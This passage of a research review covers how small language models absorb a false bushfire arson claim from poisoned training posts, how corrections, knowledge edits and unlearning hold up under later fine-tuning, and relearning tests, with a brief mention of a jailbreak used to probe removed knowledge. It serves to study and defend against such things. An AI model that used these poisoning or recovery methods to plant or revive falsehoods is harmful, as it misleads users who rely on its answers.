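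Tian and Rizoiu trained copies of a small Qwen model on the false posts, on corrected versions or on neutral text, with three runs of each. The posts made up less than 2% of the training text. They then asked the models for summaries, opinions and public briefings about the fires, mostly without mentioning arson. Of 36 answers from the models trained on the false posts, 15 said people had been arrested for arson, compared with 3 after training on the corrected posts and 1 after neutral text. Only 7 of the 15 gave the number 183, and the others gave different numbers, such as "13 people were arrested for arson".

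A second experiment varied the number and the wording separately, with 12 answers for each combination:

| Number in the training text | Wording | Answers asserting arson arrests | Answers giving 183 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | Charged | 0% | 0% |
| 24 | Arrested for arson | 58.3% | 0% |
| 183 | Charged | 0% | 41.7% |
| 183 | Arrested for arson | 66.7% | 41.7% |

Models learned the story from the wording whether or not the number was right, so a correction that changed only "183" to "24" would probably leave the claim about arson arrests in place. The reverse also seems possible, since models trained on the fully corrected posts in the first experiment usually avoided the arrest claim but gave a wrong number of charges in half their answers.

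The models also gave the false number 183 less often as training went on, but decisions based on their replies stayed wrong. Tian and Rizoiu asked the models how many people had faced charges and checked whether each reply was above 50 and above 100. The true count is below both. Between an early checkpoint and the end of training, replies of 183 fell from 22 to 3 out of 48, but wrong results on the two checks rose from 78 to 86 out of 96. Most of the replies that had been 183 became 133, which is also above both limits.

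The experiment doesn't establish that the falsehood faded after the model stopped being trained on it. Each run had 250 weight updates. The checkpoints came after 252 and 1,000 microsteps, four of which apparently make up one update. The number therefore faded between about a quarter of the way through the run and its end, within the same run that contained the false posts. Tian and Rizoiu describe no later phase of clean text and don't say when in the run the posts appeared, so the model may still have been training on "183" as it stopped repeating it.

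The rise in wrong decisions is not specific to the falsehood either. With neutral text, wrong results rose even more, from 55 to 68 of 96, and those models also often answered 133. The difference at the end of training is better evidence, with 86 wrong results after the false posts, 68 after neutral text and 48 after the corrected posts. But the models were trained on the corrected posts instead of the false ones, not after them. The bushfire study is therefore good evidence about which parts of a false claim a model learns, but only indirect evidence about correcting it. Putting the right legal categories in the prompt did remove the arrest claim from all 12 answers that Tian and Rizoiu tested.

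### Retracted claims in people

Psychologists have studied a similar problem in people. *The continued influence effect and situation models* describes a typical experiment, in which participants read a report that a waterworks shut down after dead fish appeared in the water, supposedly because a company had dumped toxic chemicals there. The report later retracts this explanation, but participants still tend to agree that the company was to blame and should take responsibility.

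*A Meta-Analytic Examination of the Continued Influence of Misinformation* (Walter and Tukachinsky, 2020) combined 32 studies with 6,527 participants and found that corrections did not entirely remove the influence of misinformation, though the average remaining effect was small (a correlation of −0.05). It also found that corrections worked less well when people had seen the misinformation several times or when the correction came after a delay.

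A false claim may also last longer if it explains other parts of a story, as the chemicals explain the dead fish and the arson explained the fires. The false documents of Slocum and colleagues likewise included supporting details, which their models later cited in arguments. Evidence is mixed on whether retracted claims continue to affect people's impressions of one another. *Did he or didn't he?* suggests this is partly because experiments on impressions often use unrelated facts about a person, which don't explain one another.

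The comparison is limited because the collapsed Qwen models did not choose the false capital more often than chance, whereas a person under continued influence might. The corrections also differ, since human participants usually read an explicit statement that the earlier claim was wrong, while Tian and Rizoiu's correction only supplied the true capitals. Training text such as "The capital of France is Paris, not Berlin" would be closer to a retraction, and might also teach a model to reject the old answer in Davidson and colleagues' yes-or-no questions.

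## Whether a corrected falsehood returns when training continues

Training often continues after a correction. A developer might fine-tune the model to write code or answer customers, and anyone who downloads an open model can train it further. The new training data may never mention France, but training on it changes weights that also help the model answer "Paris". If the correction only suppressed the falsehood, those changes could bring "Berlin" back.

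### How much change a corrected answer can survive

The survival condition of Nguyen and colleagues comes from estimating the margin after the later training. With γ again the margin m right after the correction and Δ the later change in the weights, a second-order Taylor expansion gives

new margin = γ + ⟨∇m, Δ⟩ + ½ ΔᵀHΔ

The term ⟨∇m, Δ⟩ is the first-order change in the margin, which is negative if Δ favors the old answer. The last term accounts for the margin's curvature along Δ, and H is the matrix of the margin's second derivatives. Because κ bounds the curvature, this term can lower the margin by at most (κ/2)‖Δ‖². The corrected answer therefore stays ahead if γ is greater than the first-order drop in the margin plus (κ/2)‖Δ‖².

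In the following cases, with invented numbers, κ is 1 and the later training pushes slightly towards Berlin.

| Case | γ | Direct push towards Berlin | Largest loss from bending | Lowest possible margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong correction, weights move 1 unit | 2.0 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1.3 |
| Strong correction, weights move 2 units | 2.0 | 0.4 | 2.0 | −0.4 |
| Weak correction, weights move 1 unit | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 | −0.2 |

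In the first case, the model is certain to keep ranking Paris above Berlin. In the last case, it reverts to Berlin if the margin bends downwards as sharply as κ allows. If the margin does not bend, it ends at 0.3 and Paris stays ahead even though the condition fails, so the condition is sufficient but not necessary. The second case shows that long training is risky because moving twice as far in the same direction doubles the direct push but quadruples the possible loss from bending.

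Ordinary next-word training can easily leave a small γ. In the earlier worked example, the true answer ranked first after two steps, but by a margin of only 0.4, which then grew more slowly. A developer who stops as soon as the model answers correctly may therefore leave the correction easy to reverse. Tian and Rizoiu's corrected models had much smaller margins than their clean controls, so it should take less further training to reverse their answers, unless the slopes and curvatures also differ.

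### How often old answers reappear

Nguyen and colleagues taught Qwen3-4B new answers through ordinary fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains small low-rank matrices added to the model's weights. The new answer became more probable, but the old one often kept a high probability too. They attribute this to the similarity of the two answers, because training that raises the probability of one can partly raise that of the other.

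After one such update on CounterFact, a benchmark of altered facts, the model gave the new answer to 97.76% of the prompts used in training. On paraphrased prompts, it gave the new answer only 25.29% of the time and the old one 9.81% of the time, so most of its replies matched neither.

The team then continued training the same matrices on different changed facts from the MQuAKE benchmark and counted how often old answers that had seemed gone reappeared. They compared LoRA with the editing method MEMIT; F-Learning, which makes a model forget the old answer before learning the new one; and their own method, CoRSA.

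| Method | Old answer after one update, Qwen3-4B | Old answer reappears after further updates, Llama-3.1-8B | Old answer reappears after further updates, Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 9.81% | 11.48% | 17.09% |
| MEMIT | 8.58% | 6.38% | 12.68% |
| F-Learning | 7.07% | 8.29% | 10.53% |
| CoRSA | 1.28% | 3.71% | 7.72% |

In a related experiment, the models lost more of their earlier updates when the team trained them on more new data. We would expect this from the condition, since more training usually moves the weights further.

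These rates probably overstate how often a corrected falsehood would return. CounterFact replaces true answers with false ones, so the answers that reappeared were facts from pretraining. An injected falsehood usually has less support in the training data. The later training also consisted of further changed facts, which may disturb earlier updates more than ordinary text does.

Tian and Rizoiu corrected actual falsehoods, and their Llama and Gemma models did not return to the injected answers after more training on unrelated text. This result is encouraging, but the additional training was short compared with what a developer might do next.

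### Making a correction harder to undo

Developers seldom know what a model will train on later, so they can't do much about the direct push. CoRSA, short for Conflict-Resolving and Sharpness-Aware Minimization, instead tries to increase γ and reduce κ. To increase the margin, Nguyen and colleagues add the preference loss from DPO to the usual loss on the new answer:

L = L_SFT + λ L_DPO

They set λ to 1 and use the new answer as the preferred response and the old answer as the rejected one, so training keeps widening the gap between the two even after the old answer has become unlikely.

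To reduce the curvature, they look for a solution where small changes to the weights do little harm. Each training step first finds the small change, of fixed length ρ, that would raise the loss the most:

ε = ρ ∇L / ‖∇L‖

It then calculates the gradient at the shifted weights, L′(φ + ε), and uses it to update the original weights φ. If the loss rises steeply nearby, this gradient is large and moves the model away, so training tends to settle in a flatter region. When the gradients of the two parts of the loss conflict, the method also removes the conflicting component from each.

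The search for flatter regions and the preference term both seem to help. On CounterFact, Llama-3.1-8B gave the new answer to 66.27% of paraphrased prompts with the full method, 61.07% without the preference term, 52.78% without the search for flatter regions and 49.25% with plain LoRA. But this comparison tested paraphrases, not whether old answers return, so it doesn't show how much each part contributes to durability. The theory also applies to the method less directly than it seems to, because κ describes the curvature of the margin, while the method flattens the loss.

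The method takes about 1.8 to 2.5 times as long as LoRA. It also needs the old answer for every fact it corrects, so it can't protect against a falsehood that nobody has identified.

### Losing the correction without regaining the falsehood

The condition compares only two answers, so it can hold even if a third answer overtakes both. In *On the Retention of Edited Knowledge in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Wen and Zhang (2025) found that this is common after ROME edits. They edited GPT-2 XL to give false answers, for example that Apple developed Windows Mobile 6.5. They then fine-tuned it on web text, after removing all text that contained the main words of the question or the true answer.

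Before the edit, the model assigned Microsoft a probability of 25.8%. After the edit, it assigned Apple 99.2% and Microsoft less than 0.1%. After two passes of training on the web text, its top answers were Intel at 24.7%, Nokia at 14.7% and Google at 8%. Across 50 such edits, the model usually replaced the lost answer with another of the same kind and rarely returned to the original.

The edited answers survived fine-tuning less well than a comparison set of facts from pretraining, even though the edited answers started with probabilities above 99% and the pretraining facts at around 60%. A steep slope or high curvature could explain this, because either can outweigh a large margin. Wen and Zhang suggest that the edits were fragile because they changed a single layer using a single wording, whereas pretraining presents a fact in many ways. If they are right, a correction spread over varied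 documents should last longer than one made by repeating a single sentence.

Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2025), in *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?*, found similar losses across 254 combinations of models, edits and later training. In one case, fine-tuning Llama 2 on commonsense questions reduced the success rate of 1,000 edits from 93.23% to 50.45%. One edit had changed Laurent Cars's workplace from Paris to Philadelphia, and after fine-tuning the model answered London. Another lost edit reverted to the original answer.

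Cheng and colleagues also found edits that failed at first but began to work after fine-tuning on unrelated data. One model was edited to give English as Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue. It answered "United States" after the edit and "English" after further training. They attribute this to the removal of conflicting edits and note that the answers in these cases were common words. "Berlin" might also reappear partly because it is a familiar capital, which is one more reason to compare with a clean control.

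The original answers may also have survived even though they did not return. Holmov and colleagues restored many original answers after ROME edits by removing selected weights, although Wen and Zhang conclude that ROME erases the previous knowledge well. Training on ordinary web text may be a weak way to bring an old answer back.

### Relearning tests

Unlearning researchers try harder to bring removed content back. Relearning tests train the model on some of the content, or on related text, and check whether the rest returns. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025) shows how much other tests can miss. After unlearning, a Yi-6B model's score on the removed material fell from 78.90 to 0.00. Relearning raised it to 78.21, while paraphrased prompts, a jailbreak, five examples in the prompt and reduced numerical precision raised it to no more than 0.03.

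But if the new training text contains the removed facts, the model may just be learning them again. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, avoid this by testing different facts from those used for retraining. One of their datasets listed the years of major events in the 20th century. They tried to remove all the facts from Llama 3 8B, retrained it on four-fifths of them and tested the remaining fifth. Learning when one event happened reveals little about the date of another. They measured

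recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining / accuracy of the original model after the same retraining

Both accuracies are on the held-out facts. For facts learned in pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88% for every tested unlearning method that had not badly damaged the model's other abilities.

One of these methods trained the model on incorrect answers, which resembles a correction with truth and falsehood reversed. The true answers came back there too, but this method had lowered accuracy less than the others, so there was less to recover and the high recovery rate is weaker evidence.

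Deeb and Roger also found signs that facts learned in an extra round of fine-tuning are easier to remove than facts from pretraining. Most experiments on correction plant falsehoods by fine-tuning, so they may overstate how durable corrections would be for misconceptions that a model picked up from the web.

The same design could test corrections directly. An experimenter could teach a model 100 unrelated falsehoods, correct all of them, retrain it on 80 and see whether the other 20 return. A control model that never learned the falsehoods would need the same retraining, because learning 80 false answers could also teach a model to answer wrongly in general. The other 20 would count as returning only if the corrected model gave those specific false answers more often than the control did.

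Training on text that contains none of the removed facts can still bring them back. *BLUR* (2025), a benchmark for unlearning, includes relearning texts that range from loosely related passages to meaningless placeholder text. All of them partly reversed unlearning, and texts that overlapped more with the removed material had a stronger effect. Placeholder text can't supply the missing facts, so the recovered information must have come from the model's weights.

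*Rethinking Benign Relearning* identifies similar sentence structure as a major cause of unlearned content returning. If this also applies to corrections, training on "The capital of Spain is Madrid" might help bring back "The capital of France is Berlin". But many unlearning methods only make the old content less likely or disrupt the model's internal activity that produces it. A correction also teaches a competing answer, which could make the correction harder to undo.

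### What a fast return shows

The number of fine-tuning steps needed to restore a fact is, by itself, weak evidence of whether the fact was removed or only hidden. Deeb and Roger point out that no particular number separates the two, and that some unlearning methods deliberately slow fine-tuning. *When Forgotten Facts Return* (2026) studies models that represent networks of linked facts. It instead compares the unlearned model with one retrained without the facts, after fine-tuning both in the same way.

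Zhou (2026), in *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning*, made a similarly careful comparison for single facts. The experiment used 576 invented facts, such as "Myrorak's element is zoridium", and gave Qwen2.5-1.5B one of three histories for each:

| History | What the model read |
|---|---|
| Learned | Myrorak's element is zoridium |
| Control | Myrorak and zoridium, but in separate, unrelated statements |
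| Wrong | Myrorak's element is queltrium |

Zhou then trained all versions on a stream of other invented facts, which made them partly forget the earlier ones. Next, Zhou trained each version on the same two sentences stating the correct fact and tested it with new wording. The score was the log-odds of the correct answer among eight options.

Over the first 16 updates, the model gained an average of 0.177 more on facts it had once learned than on the control facts. This saved about 0.7 of an update, roughly 18% of the 3.7 to 4 updates a new fact required. The advantage appeared with all three random seeds but was small in practical terms.

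The model had not completely forgotten the learned facts, which still had an advantage of about 0.4 in log-odds before the retraining. The faster learning remained after Zhou adjusted for this. A harsher recipe almost eliminated the initial advantage by ruining the model, so testing that model would have revealed nothing about memory.

The model learned the correct answer about as quickly after training on the false one as after the control training, though there were hints of a slight delay. This does not show that the false answer disappeared. To test that, Zhou would have had to retrain the models on "queltrium" and see whether those that had learned it before picked it up faster than those that hadn't.

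If a corrected falsehood returns faster than in a matched control, this shows that the earlier training left an effect on the weights. That effect may be a complete stored fact or only a slight preference for zoridium over the other seven answers, which could also shorten relearning by part of an update. The log-probability traces reported in *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* don't distinguish between these possibilities either.

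A slow return doesn't prove that the falsehood was erased, either. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) reports that relearning varies greatly with the format of the text, even when the information is the same. A falsehood might not return when the model trains on multiple-choice questions but still return when it trains on encyclopedia sentences.

### Forgetting that reverses

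Models sometimes become unable to recall facts long before they lose them. *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (2025) describes a model whose accuracy on an old task fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within 150 steps of training on a new one. The experimenters then retrained it on half of the old data and tested it on the other half. Accuracy returned to nearly 100% if they did this during those 150 steps, and to 96% if they waited until the new training ended.

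Palit and colleagues saw accuracy on old facts collapse and then recover without any retraining on them, as the shared shift in the network's representations reversed. The number of steps before accuracy reached its lowest point varied by up to a factor of three with the learning rate and batch size, but accuracy on the new facts was always nearly the same at that point. A higher learning rate made the collapse deeper. A temporary collapse could mislead someone who tests for a falsehood soon after new training begins, because the false answer might be missing at step 100 and back at step 1,000 even though no text had repeated it.

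How long the forgetting stays reversible depends on the training. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained small networks on sequences from an artificial grammar, then continued training them on sequences that used only some of its rules. The networks quickly stopped producing sequences with the missing rules. They could still interpret those rules when they appeared in the input, and lost this ability only after orders of magnitude more training.

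The team explains the difference by how the weights move. Their training algorithm, Adam, changes each weight by roughly the learning rate η at every step. If every change has the same sign, a weight moves a distance of about ηt in t steps. If the changes are random, they partly cancel and it moves only about η√t. The number of steps needed to move a distance d is therefore

steady push: t ≈ d / η

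random noise: t ≈ (d / η)²

In runs at three learning rates, the time to suppress the missing rules followed the first formula, and the time to lose the underlying representations followed the second. At a tenth of the learning rate, suppressing the rules would take about ten times as many steps, and losing the representations about a hundred times as many. Training at a very low rate, as in Olmo 3's preference stage, could therefore change a model's answers while leaving most of the underlying representations intact. A penalty that kept the weights near their starting values also preserved the missing rules, in some cases indefinitely.

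Luo and colleagues found a similar pattern with natural language. They trained a model on English and French, then on English alone. The model stopped writing French well before step 100, but the underlying representations didn't begin to decay until around step 100. When they reintroduced French before the decay began, the model recovered it immediately. After that point, its ability to relearn French dropped sharply.

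A language is much broader than a single fact, and the English text did not contradict the French, whereas a correction directly lowers the probability of the false answer, at least while that answer is still fairly likely. Even so, the experiment suggests that the timing of a relearning test matters. A falsehood that a few examples can revive soon after its correction might be much harder to revive after long training on other text. By then, the same random changes may also have worn away true facts that the later text did not repeat.
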